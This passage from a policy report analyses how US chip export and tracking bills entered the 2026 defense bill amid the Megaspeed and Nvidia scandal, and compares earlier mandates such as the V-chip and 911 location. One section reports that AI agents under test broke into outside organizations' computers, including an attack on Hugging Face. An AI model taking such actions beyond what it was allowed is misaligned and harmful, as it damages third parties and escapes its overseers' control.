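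The urgency faded before the bill could become law. In June Huizenga was still trying to add it to the House defense bill, and in July Senate supporters also tried to pass it that way. An indictment in March was poorly timed for this, because Congress usually finishes the defense bill in December, nine months later.

### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centers, imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to press reports that C4ADS (2026) cites in its study of smuggling routes. C4ADS adds that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China. It is unknown how many of the chips, if any, went on to China.

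US officials suspected Megaspeed long before it became famous. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether the company was diverting chips, and the Justice Department now leads the inquiry, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Nvidia says it stopped new shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that Commerce agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

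On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Officials did not believe Huang knew she was gathering information for China, according to NDTV's *From 'Spy Affair' To 'Nothing Wrong' In 11 Days*.

The spying claim is disputed. The US attorney general said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about it, and CNN reported that the available intelligence did not establish that she was a spy, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang*. Singapore's home affairs ministry said it had investigated her, but not for espionage. The Chinese government denies the claim, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The Korea Times reported that Huang told the Senate Nvidia had found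 no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still looking into it.

The table lists the events of the affair alongside Congress's response. Many of the dates come from *AI, spies and Jensen Huang*, a timeline by the news agency AFP published in The Straits Times.

| Date, 2026 | Events outside Congress | Response in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October | The New York Times reports the spying allegation. | |
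| 3 November | Democrats win control of both chambers in the midterm elections. | |
| 8–9 November | Huang admits an affair, and Nvidia's board opens an inquiry. | Sponsors of the three chip bills call for putting them in the defense bill. |
| 12–13 November | Huang resigns. Malaysia says it is investigating a local Megaspeed subsidiary. | House Speaker Mike Johnson describes a growing consensus for limits on chip exports. Committees call Huang to testify. |
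| 16 November | Commerce issues its rule on remote access. | |
| 23 November | Nvidia's board reinstates Huang after pressure from Trump. Commerce blacklists Megaspeed. | Democrats and some Republicans denounce the reinstatement. |
| 1–2 December | | House members question Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, in private. |
| 3 December | | Scott accepts the chip measures, and his committee then questions Huang in public. |

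### What the scandal changed

The bills were moving well before October. Negotiations had gone on for months, and by the time Huang resigned, the chip security requirement was either in the Senate's version of the defense bill, according to The Korea Times, or in a proposed amendment to it, according to Mollenkamp (2026), *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*. But in late September Nvidia and AMD were pressing the administration to get lawmakers to strip chip provisions from the bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, which relays a Politico report. Their main target was the AI Overwatch Act. They wanted changes to the Chip Security Act, so location checks were probably easier for them to accept than the AI Overwatch Act.

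C4ADS had published its findings on Megaspeed's ownership on 9 September, less than three weeks before that report of lobbying. People who followed chip smuggling therefore already knew about the alleged diversion, and it had not discouraged the chipmakers from asking the White House for help. The later story gave members of Congress who knew little about export controls a reason to take a position, because it also involved an alleged foreign spy and the head of one of the world's most valuable companies, who was close to the president.

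Several leaders did so within two weeks. Johnson said on 12 November that he favored limiting China's access to advanced chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to keep the provisions in the final bill. Several of the bills were already advancing, and Owen Tedford, an analyst at Beacon Research, said the bills had clearly gained momentum, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*. Sponsors such as Foster, Banks and Warren also cited the scandal, but they already supported the bills, so their statements are weaker evidence of its effect.

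The scandal also weakened Nvidia and the White House, which had together defeated a chip measure in 2025. In November 2026 Nvidia was without Jensen Huang, its most effective lobbyist, for 11 days. When he returned, Trump told CNBC that "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do", according to WPXI's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid*. Anyone in the White House who then asked negotiators to drop a tracking requirement would have seemed to be doing Nvidia another favor, and Democrats were already accusing the White House of favoring the company. At the hearing Warren called the affair a corruption scandal as well as a security one, and Huang confirmed that Nvidia had given $25 million toward Trump's White House ballroom. The White House denies that Trump's holdings of Nvidia stock create a conflict of interest, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen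 Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*.

Republicans who led the House inquiries were just as critical of the company. Mast accused Huang of "a willful blindness" to the security risks of his chips, and lawmakers said Teter had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Their doubts about Nvidia's controls made it harder to argue that a voluntary tracking program would be enough. But the hearing came too late to affect the negotiations. Scott, the last negotiator to agree, had accepted the three measures shortly before he opened it, according to Eastland, so he was not won over by Huang's public admission that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips.

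According to Eastland, the negotiators changed the bills little, as Kingdon would expect when a policy window opens for an existing proposal. Commerce's response was faster and more original. Its November rule dealt with rented chips, which the Chip Security Act barely covers.

The scandal's effect is hard to separate from that of the elections. Democrats won both chambers five days after the first report, partly by campaigning against the AI industry and data centers. The Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times credits the new momentum to both the scandal and the elections. Opponents who delayed the bills until January would have faced a Democratic Congress and possibly a stricter measure, so they had a reason to settle in December. But Republican sponsors such as Banks and Ricketts made their case by pointing to Nvidia and Megaspeed, and Johnson spoke on the day Huang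 resigned. Both events contributed, but the scandal better explains why Republican leaders joined in.

The timing also helped, because the scandal broke about five weeks before negotiators were due to finish the defense bill, which is one of Kingdon's scheduled policy windows. If the story had appeared in January 2027, sponsors would have had to reintroduce their bills in a new Congress and wait for other legislation to attach them to.

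Location checks would address only part of the Megaspeed affair. Huang testified that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after the company blocked some inspections. A ping doesn't require a customer to let inspectors in, and a server that failed to respond might have revealed a problem earlier. Warren said at the hearing that Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in data centers where they should not be, including a project in Shanghai (Hendrix). Location checks are the right kind of tool for detecting that, if the reports are true.

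But no chip feature would stop a foreign intelligence service from approaching an executive or make him tell his board about it, as William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang point out in CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026). They argue that intelligence gathering, smuggling, conflicts of interest and personal misconduct need different evidence and different remedies, and that the public record does not show that anyone transferred Nvidia's technology. Their warning is a good reason not to write new law in response to the scandal, but it is a weaker argument against the Chip Security Act, which its sponsors had written to address smuggling long before.

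### Why AI accidents did not lead to chip features

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into outside organizations' computers more than once in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for AI companies to admit outside evaluators and coordinate on the pace of progress, and for global cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

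The break-ins fit much of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, since they were sudden and suggested that worse could follow. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. In November, House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting her FRONTIER Act to require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new ones. As Lau and colleagues describe them, neither the caucus nor Trahan's changes involve chip features.

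The most direct reason is that the available bill, the Chip Security Act, addresses a different problem, exported chips whose location is in doubt. OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own tests and knew where their computers were. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment even exempts chips inside the United States. No comparable bill covered the features that bear more closely on dangerous AI, such as reporting how a chip is used or blocking it from operating without a license. The sponsors had dropped the study of workload checks and of ways to alter chips in August 2025, nearly a year before the attack on Hugging Face. Foster's planned boot lock comes closer, but he has described it as a way to enforce export licenses.

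Advocates could still argue that a regulator able to halt chips would not have to trust an AI company to stop a dangerous system. The 2026 incidents only weakly support that argument, because OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it identified them. A legal order is also a simpler way to make an American company comply, since its offices, staff and money are subject to the courts. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the authority to halt the deployment of extremely risky AI models, which would not require a kill switch. Chip features are most useful where courts have little power, such as at a data center abroad whose real owner is unknown.

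The coalition behind chip tracking would also be harder to hold together if its members had to agree about AI safety. Scott opened the December hearing by calling AI a race that the United States must not lose, a view that is hard to reconcile with slowing development. Warren said at the same hearing that she wanted to rein in "unlimited development of artificial intelligence". But she added that, whatever people thought of AI regulation, she had met no American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI. The two senators could therefore support the same chip bill. Safety groups that lobby for location checks, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, have likewise emphasized smuggling and safer exports.

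The accidents may still have helped the chip bills indirectly. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. If the break-ins added to that mood, they helped elect a Congress that is more willing to regulate the industry. But voters also disliked data centers for other reasons, such as electricity prices, water use and noise. Because the poll asked about AI and data centers together, its results don't separate these complaints from concerns about AI.

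A serious attempt at the global cooperation that Amodei wants could connect the two debates. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of large AI models, each would want evidence of how the other was using its chips, and a location check would not provide it. Congress would then have a reason to consider making chips report their usage at home as well as abroad, which none of the bills now before it would require.

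## Two defense bills: chip rules dropped in 2025 and accepted by negotiators in 2026

Congress tried to pass chip export rules through the annual defense bill in both 2025 and 2026. In December 2025 negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act, although the Senate had passed it two months earlier as part of its defense bill. In December 2026 they accepted the Chip Security Act and two related bills, although neither chamber appears to have passed any of the three as part of its defense bill. Being in a chamber's bill evidently mattered less than whether anyone powerful objected in the final weeks.

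### The GAIN AI Act in 2025

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. It would have required chipmakers to give American buyers priority before exporting advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern". In the bill's text, Banks argued that demand "far exceeds the supply" and that American companies were waiting "many months, if not longer" for chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, proposed adding the act to the defense bill in September. The Senate included the act in the version it passed in early October, according to an article from The Hill copied on the blog spiegelstuff (2025).

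Nvidia replied that none of its American customers was short of chips. The White House reportedly opposed the act after hearing this from the company (The Star, *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms*, 2025). Nvidia's claim was plausible for its largest customers, since cloud executives had said that electricity limited them more than chips did. It was less plausible for small buyers, because a company with more orders than chips chooses whom to serve first, and start-ups have little bargaining power.

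Nvidia also lobbied hard against the act. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks told Jensen Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it, and that Huang had called it "detrimental" to the United States. Eastland reports that Huang did not recall the comment, though he had made it to reporters at the Capitol in late 2025. The $5 million figure comes from Banks. His complaint had some merit, because Huang had just told the senators that the most advanced chips should go to American companies, which is close to what the act would have required.

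A month after negotiators dropped the act, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, gave the clearest public statement of the White House's objection while criticizing a different bill, the AI Overwatch Act. According to Roll Call, he shared a post arguing that the bill would limit the president's freedom over chip exports and handicap Trump in dealing with China, and he added the word "Correct". The administration does not seem to have objected to putting American buyers first. In January 2026 Commerce allowed H200 sales to China only if they did not delay American orders. This rule gave Banks much of what he had wanted, but the administration could rewrite it without asking Congress.

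No member of Congress had to vote on removing the act. Negotiators settled the text in private, and the House Armed Services Committee released more than 3,000 pages on a Sunday night in December, according to MeriTalk. So the public record shows who lobbied for the removal but not which negotiators agreed to it.

Negotiators also left out a provision to override state AI laws, which Trump and leading Republicans had supported. The final bill did restrict American investment in Chinese technology companies. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, presented this as one of three wins for his committee, none of them a chip rule, in Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Highlights Banking Wins in FY26 NDAA, Condemns CCP Influence* (2025). The Senate passed the bill by 77 votes to 20, and Trump signed it the next day. Congress was thus willing to pass a China measure that year, but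 not one that Nvidia and the White House both opposed.

### The Chip Security Act's first attempt

The Chip Security Act had much less support in 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga filed it in August as an amendment to the House defense bill, but members file hundreds of amendments, and the House Rules Committee decides which ones reach the floor. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had not yet approved the act, so Huizenga could not cite a vote as evidence of support.

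The final law did not include the Chip Security Act. Press accounts of that autumn's lobbying concern the GAIN AI Act, and there is little evidence that anyone had to fight to keep the Chip Security Act out. Its absence is therefore a weak sign of how much opposition it faced. More probably, its sponsors had not yet done the work that gets a measure into the defense bill, such as winning a committee vote and persuading the senators in charge to adopt it.

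### Three bills in 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved three chip bills between January and April 2026. The Chip Security Act was the only one that nobody voted against.

| Bill | What it would do | Committee vote | Reported changes by December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern, and give Congress a chance to block licenses for others | 42–2, with one member voting present, 21 January | Ban shortened from two years to at least 18 months; limits on Chinese use of overseas data centers added |
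| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | 42–0, 26 March | No specific change reported |
| Match Act | Press allies to match American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China, and impose the limits on foreign companies if talks fail | 36–8, 22 April | Companies may service restricted machines already in China if Washington permits it |

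The vote totals come from American Compass, a conservative think tank. The account of the changes comes mostly from Eastland and a July news item reposted by Senator Banks's office.

The AI Overwatch Act, whose Senate version Banks sponsors, is the closest successor to the GAIN AI Act. It would require a license to export chips above one performance threshold and ban sales to countries of concern above a higher one. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, praised the ban because it would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. As introduced, the bill also required Commerce to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licenses, so that Congress could block them by enacting a joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff. The ban would limit sales more than this power would, because a president could veto the resolution, and Congress would then need two-thirds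 of both chambers to stop the sale.

The administration was divided over this bill from the start. Sacks opposed it publicly, but Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said he had based his final committee text partly on "technical assistance" from the administration. Mast also presented the bill as support for limits Trump had already set, which let Republicans vote for it without appearing to oppose the president.

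The vote for the Chip Security Act was 42–0 because the act does not block any sales, the committee's text lets exporters comply through audits, and the Super Micro indictment had come a week earlier. The Match Act lost eight votes, perhaps because it puts pressure on allied countries and their companies.

### Were the measures already in the Senate's bill?

Accounts disagree on whether the 2026 defense bill already included these measures. In November The Korea Times reported that the Senate version "already includes" all three, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, spoke as if it did. Asianet Newsable wrote that the AI Overwatch Act was added to the bill in July. But Kasanmascheff wrote that, as of 23 November, the chip ban was part of a proposed Senate amendment.

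The bill shows that Kasanmascheff was right. The Senate Armed Services Committee sent S. 4784 to the full Senate on 15 June. The bill's table of contents, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), lists no section for any of the three. Huizenga's draft of the Chip Security Act that month was more than 20 pages long, so a provision like it would have had its own heading. The closest is section 1248, which calls for a yearly assessment of how much certain AI chips contribute to China's military.

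On 15 July the news item reposted by Banks's office reported, citing unnamed sources, that all three measures would be in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill prepare for the floor. The Senate never voted on the package. On 14 July a motion to begin debating the defense bill had won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Most of the resistance came from Democrats who objected to the Iran war and the bill's cost, not to the chip rules. The Senate's leaders withdrew the motion on 23 July, according to BillTrack50. In mid-October Cooper and Burke were still comparing the House bill with the committee's text.

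The House bill probably also lacked the measures. Huizenga filed the Chip Security Act as an amendment again on 28 June 2026. The Rules Committee allowed 320 floor amendments, and the House passed the bill on 22 July. Kasanmascheff found nothing in it comparable to the Senate's proposed chip ban. American Compass was still urging House leaders to join the senators who supported the three measures.

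People who said the measures were in "the Senate version" were treating an agreement among Senate leaders as the Senate's position. In practice the difference was small, because the leaders of the armed services committees have often skipped a formal conference and written a compromise text themselves, and they can include whatever they and the other relevant chairmen accept. The difference would have mattered more if the chip provisions had needed a recorded vote to survive.

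### From September to Scott's consent

In late September Nvidia and AMD tried to repeat the success of the year before by asking the administration to intervene with Congress. Both companies had good access to the administration. Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had sat at the head table at the previous week's state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping, and Huang was about to join Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson for a White House meeting on AI. According to Asianet Newsable, which relays Politico's reporting, the companies argued that broad restrictions would push China to develop its own chips faster and cause American companies to lose the Chinese market.

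A month later, on 29 October, the Megaspeed scandal broke, and on 3 November Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. On Monday 9 November, sponsors of all three bills called for their inclusion in the defense bill, and within days House leaders of both parties had spoken in favor of limits on chip exports. Mast disclosed the same Monday that the White House had added provisions on overseas data centers to the AI Overwatch Act. Administration officials had also given technical advice on the Match Act. After Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, cited the decision as a reason for Congress to act.

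By early December only Scott's agreement was missing. His Banking Committee handles export controls in the Senate, so he could have held up the measures even though the other leaders supported them. He signaled his support for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Eastland reports that people familiar with the talks expected the text to be released that week. As of 4 December negotiators had not released it, and neither chamber had voted on it.

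### Who wanted the chip measures

Republicans who want to slow China's progress in AI were the largest group of supporters in Congress. They considered the location check the smallest of the three measures. Mast compared advanced chips to weapons, whose foreign sales Congress already reviews, and said he would have no business interfering if the chips were only for video games. Senator Pete Ricketts, who sponsored the Match Act, was more concerned about the machines China needs to make its own chips.

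Democrats shared that aim. Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three bills, also wanted to expose Nvidia's dealings with Trump. Meeks objected to the H200 sales and had introduced a bill in December 2025 to prohibit them. The Chip Security Act would not have stopped those sales, so Democrats had a reason to insist on the full package.

Conservative organizations helped win over Republicans who might otherwise have followed Sacks. The post that Sacks endorsed also claimed that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were behind the AI Overwatch Act. That charge is hard to believe of American Compass, Heritage Action or the Foundation for American Innovation. The three groups wrote jointly to Johnson and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, in support of all three measures. They wanted the final bill to strengthen export controls, which they credited with large benefits.

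FDD Action and American Compass both described the Chip Security Act as a technology requirement, although audits could satisfy the committee's text. The loose wording probably helped the coalition, because people who wanted tracking could read the act as requiring it, while wavering members could read it as requiring only inventory checks.

AI-safety groups, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lobbied for the Chip Security Act as a way to curb smuggling, not as a step toward verifying international agreements on AI. Location-technology companies such as GeoComply had a commercial motive, since exporters might need their services.

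### Who opposed them

Nvidia and AMD wanted the AI Overwatch provisions removed because those would shut them out of sales. They only wanted the Chip Security Act changed, though it's unclear what changes they proposed. Equipment makers cared about the Match Act. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. In one concession to the companies, the measure now requires them to ask for American permission to service restricted machines there, instead of banning them outright from doing so.

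A former congressman made the broadest case against all three measures in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, mid-November 2026). He had voted for the 1998 defense bill, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles and fighter jets after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American controls. He fears that buyers of AI chips will also avoid American products. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

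The satellite case is a warning, but it fits the other two bills better than the Chip Security Act. Satellite buyers left to escape licensing rules that could delay or block a purchase. A location check does neither, unless an exporter can't carry it out. Huawei's sales inside China are also weak evidence about buyers elsewhere, since Beijing has been steering Chinese companies toward domestic chips. The satellite case is more useful as a lesson about how long a bad chip rule could last if a defense bill made it law. Once the satellite rule was in law, the president could not simply undo it, and Congress did not give him the power to relax it until the defense bill it passed in December 2012.

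Beijing also objected. Chow reported its protest two days after word spread of the Senate manager's amendment. The protest probably did the measures no harm in Congress, since members who supported the bills to constrain China were unlikely to abandon them because China objected.

### Why the results differed

Several things changed between the two years, and the measures were different, so any ranking of the causes is a judgment. The Chip Security Act's weaker text explains only part of the change. Its sponsors had already accepted audits and added the kill-switch clause by August 2025, but the act still failed to get into that year's bill. The further concessions in the June 2026 draft must have made it easier to accept. But negotiators also accepted the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months, while the GAIN AI Act would only have put Chinese buyers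 behind American ones. If a mild text mattered most, the GAIN AI Act should have survived in 2025 and the AI Overwatch Act should have failed in 2026.

Softer industry opposition probably explains why the Chip Security Act was the least contested of the three measures, but not why all three succeeded. Chipmakers went easier on that act, and Nvidia's announcement on 30 November that it would require some customers to use its tracking software made it awkward to call the idea impractical. They did not go easier on the AI Overwatch Act, but it was included too.

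Combining the bills probably helped the Chip Security Act. Chipmakers can ask the White House for only so many favors, and they focused most of their effort on the AI Overwatch Act. The larger package also gave negotiators more to trade, such as the concession on servicing machines. But it tied the Chip Security Act, which had a 42–0 vote, to the Match Act, which eight committee members had opposed, and objections to the Match Act could have caused the whole package to be dropped.

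The White House's role was the largest difference. In 2025 it backed Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act. In 2026 it endorsed none of the three bills but helped write parts of the AI Overwatch Act. The bills also survived the stage when, as Eastland notes, the White House usually lobbies for final changes. That stage is its best chance to remove something. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump would have to sign almost any defense bill. However, presidents have vetoed six since the 1970s. Trump vetoed one of them, but Congress overrode him.

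The scandal explains part of this change, but probably not all of it. The administration had recommended exploring location verification in July 2025 and had given technical help on the AI Overwatch Act by January 2026. Mast disclosed the White House's additions less than two weeks after the scandal broke, and officials may have begun drafting them before it broke. But Nvidia and AMD still thought in late September that the administration might help them. The scandal seems to have ended that possibility by making any further favor to Nvidia embarrassing.

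The election gave Republican leaders a reason to settle in December, and they also needed Democratic votes for the defense bill. The 2025 bill passed the Senate with 77 votes, 17 more than it might have needed. In July 2026 the Senate could not begin debate on that year's bill, and the House passed its version by four votes. Jeffries, Schumer and Warren all wanted the chip measures, and Republican leaders gave up little by accepting them because many of their own members wanted them too. No report on the negotiations describes a trade of chip measures for Democratic votes, but one would help explain why the leaders kept rules that the White House had not endorsed. The need for Democratic votes would have given supporters of the chip measures leverage that supporters of the GAIN AI Act did not have in 2025.

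## Earlier US mandates: the V-chip, 911 location, the broadcast flag and the Clipper chip

The Chip Security Act follows earlier US attempts to make companies build a public purpose into their products. Since the 1990s the government has required televisions that let parents block programs and mobile networks that can locate people who call 911. It also tried to require digital televisions that limit copying, and it promoted an encryption chip that let the police listen in. A court struck down the copying rule before it took effect, and the encryption chip found few buyers. The program-blocking and 911 rules did take effect, probably because regulators had clear authority and gave companies more time when they asked for it. But few parents used the blocking feature, and regulators were still fining phone companies over 911 location 25 years after the first order.

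### The V-chip: in every new television, but seldom used

In the mid-1990s many parents and politicians wanted a way to keep children from seeing sex and violence on television. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress declared that parents should have "timely information" about programs and tools to block them. The tool was the V-chip, a circuit in the television that reads a rating sent with each program in a hidden part of the signal, which already carried closed captions. A parent sets a password and chooses which ratings to block, and the television hides the picture and sound of programs with those ratings.

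Buyers of new televisions paid for the V-chip. According to CBS News' *V-Chips For The Next Generation*, a spokesman for the manufacturers put the cost at perhaps $5 to $20 a set and added that "Nobody has been clamoring for them." Broadcasters feared that blocking would reduce their audiences and advertising revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (2011).

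The 1996 law explicitly told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone service, to require a blocking feature in televisions with screens of 13 inches or more. The FCC's *Technical Requirements to Enable Blocking of Video Programming based on Program Ratings* (1998) shows that this clear wording also limited what the agency could do. Philips asked the FCC to exempt televisions made for hotels, hospitals and airports, and the FCC refused because the law exempted only small screens. The FCC also dropped its plan to cover plug-in tuner boards for computers, because a board sold separately has no screen.

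Broadcasters at first opposed the V-chip and questioned whether it violated the First Amendment. Under political pressure, their executives met President Bill Clinton in February 1996 and agreed to devise a ratings system. Television manufacturers objected mainly to the schedule. The FCC had proposed that half of new models include the V-chip by July 1998 and the rest by July 1999. The manufacturers replied that designing a television takes 18 to 24 months and that they couldn't start until the FCC settled the technical standard.

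The FCC gave manufacturers until July 1999 to put V-chips in half of their new television models and until January 2000 for the rest. "We listened to their concerns about timing," its chairman, William Kennard, said, according to Next TV's *FCC Approves V-Chip, TV Ratings*. The FCC also adopted the electronics industry's standard for transmitting ratings, and no company or group proposed a different one. Since January 2000, every new television of 13 inches or more sold in the United States has had to include a V-chip.

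Parents mostly ignored it. The Kaiser Family Foundation's *Few Parents Use V-Chip to Block TV Sex and Violence* (2001) reports a survey of 800 parents, 40 percent of whom owned a television with a V-chip. More than half of these owners (53 percent) did not know they had one. Of those who did know, 36 percent had used it. That works out to 17 percent of owners, or 7 percent of all parents. A later Kaiser survey put use at 15 percent of all parents. (The Congressional Research Service credits its figures to 2007 in one place and to 2004 in another.)

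Researchers who interviewed and visited families found several reasons why the V-chip went unused or failed to work. About a third of the families that had never tried it said they didn't need it, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2003), and others trusted their children to choose well. Several families programmed it but missed the last step, locking the settings with a password, and didn't know that it was blocking nothing. In 2007 the FCC concluded that the V-chip was of limited effectiveness in protecting children from violent programs. Of the parents who had used it, however, 61 percent called it "very" useful.

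### 911 location: repeated delays, then stricter rules

A 911 dispatcher can send help to a landline caller who can't speak, because the phone is tied to an address. A mobile phone isn't, and a caller on a highway may not know where they are. The FCC first made rules on this on 12 June 1996, when it ordered wireless carriers to provide "Enhanced 911" (FCC 1997). In Phase I, carriers had to give the dispatcher the caller's number and the cell tower handling the call, and in Phase II, the location of the phone itself.

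The 911 location plan came out of a consensus process that included public-safety officials and the carriers. Carriers and their customers paid for the new handsets and network equipment, and local 911 call centers needed equipment to receive the data. The FCC had strong authority over the carriers because they need its licenses to use the airwaves. Congress later added legislation.

The FCC set accuracy targets and let carriers choose the technology. Under rules from 1999, carriers that used location equipment in the handset had to locate 67 percent of 911 calls to within 50 meters and 95 percent to within 150 meters. Carriers that calculated the position from their networks had to meet looser limits of 100 and 300 meters.

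Carriers usually responded by asking for more time. In 2000 the FCC kept 1 October 2001 as the start of Phase II, but gave carriers that relied on handsets to locate callers seven more months to begin selling handsets that could do so (FCC 2000). By mid-2003 T-Mobile, AT&T Wireless and Cingular had each settled with the agency on a later schedule (FCC 2003). An FCC statement on earlier waivers acknowledged that the interim predictions about the technology "simply missed their mark", but stressed that the main deadline had not moved and that 95 percent of handsets still had to be able to report their location by 31 December 2005.

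Carriers then asked for relief from that deadline too. Two trade groups sought to suspend it, according to the FCC's *Joint Petition of CTIA and the Rural Cellular Association* (2007), and Sprint Nextel wanted two more years. Congress had already told the FCC, in the ENHANCE 911 Act, to grant small carriers waivers if "strict enforcement" would reduce consumers' access to emergency services, a provision that another FCC order quotes.

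Call centers also contributed to the delay. At one point only about 40 percent of 911 call centers could receive Phase II data, according to National Emergency Number Association figures reported by RCR Wireless. Until the rest upgraded, their dispatchers could not see where a caller was, even if the carrier had fully complied. The association was nonetheless impatient with small carriers, saying, "We would rather see results than waivers."

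The FCC later made the rules stricter. In 2007 it set yearly steps toward a deadline of 11 September 2012 (FCC 2010). Its *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2010) then required carriers to meet the accuracy targets in each county or each call center's area. If a carrier can average its results over a whole network, excellent results in cities can hide a mountain county where it seldom locates callers. The FCC also decided to phase out the looser standard for network-based location, as Ford reported in *FCC to sunset network-based accuracy rules for 911 service*.

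In 2015 the FCC extended the rules to indoor calls, where a dispatcher may also need to know which floor the caller is on. Carriers had to supply this vertical location in the 25 largest markets by April 2021, in the 50 largest by April 2023 and nationwide by April 2025. The agency rejected arguments for a slower schedule, according to its *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2021).

In February 2021, Verizon, T-Mobile and AT&T asked for an 18-month extension. Under settlements that June, they got no extension and paid $100,000 each, according to the International Association of Fire Chiefs (2021). The fine was trivial for companies of that size. The requirement to hand over, within seven days, all the vertical location data they could produce anywhere in the country probably mattered more. "Six years is too long to wait," said Jessica Rosenworcel, the FCC's acting chairwoman,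 in an agency statement (FCC, 2021).

Enhanced 911 requires no effort from the caller, so it helps even people who have never heard of it, whereas most V-chip owners who had never heard of the chip got no benefit from it.

### The broadcast flag: a rule without a statute

When American television moved from analog to digital broadcasting, film studios and broadcasters worried that viewers would make perfect copies of programs and share them online. They asked the FCC to require a "broadcast flag", a code in the broadcast that prevents televisions and computers that recognize it from redistributing the program. Viacom, which owned CBS, threatened to stop the network's high-definition programs without such a rule, according to Next TV's *Court Won't Salute FCC's Broadcast Flag*.

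Device makers and their customers would have paid for the broadcast flag technology, while program owners would have benefited. Thousands of people wrote to the FCC, many of them to object. Critics said the threat of copying was exaggerated, the flag would protect programs poorly and it would hold back new products. The FCC conceded that widespread copying was "not imminent" but wanted to act in advance. In November 2003 it required digital receivers made from 1 July 2005 to include the technology.

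No statute mentioned a broadcast flag rule. The FCC relied on its "ancillary jurisdiction", an implied power to regulate matters closely tied to the duties Congress has given it. Philips, a television maker, argued that if this power covered the broadcast flag, the FCC could regulate every consumer device, and Congress would never have needed to pass laws about particular ones. Commissioner Kathleen Abernathy voted for the rule but also doubted the agency's authority, and she hoped a court would decide the question before the deadline.

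Nine groups representing libraries and consumers sued over the FCC's broadcast flag rule, and the D.C. Circuit appeals court unanimously struck it down on 6 May 2005 in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*. To use its ancillary power, the FCC had to show that its general grant of authority covered the subject and that the rule helped it carry out a duty Congress had assigned. The general grant covers communication by wire or radio, and it covers a television only while the set is receiving a broadcast. The flag had no effect until the broadcast was over, so the rule failed the first requirement, and the court did not need to decide whether it also conflicted with copyright law.

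The court contrasted the flag with a 1962 law in which Congress expressly authorized the FCC to require television sets that could receive the higher-numbered UHF channels. The libraries had also drawn this comparison, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *D.C. Circuit Vacates FCC's Digital Television "Broadcast Flag" Regulations* (2005).

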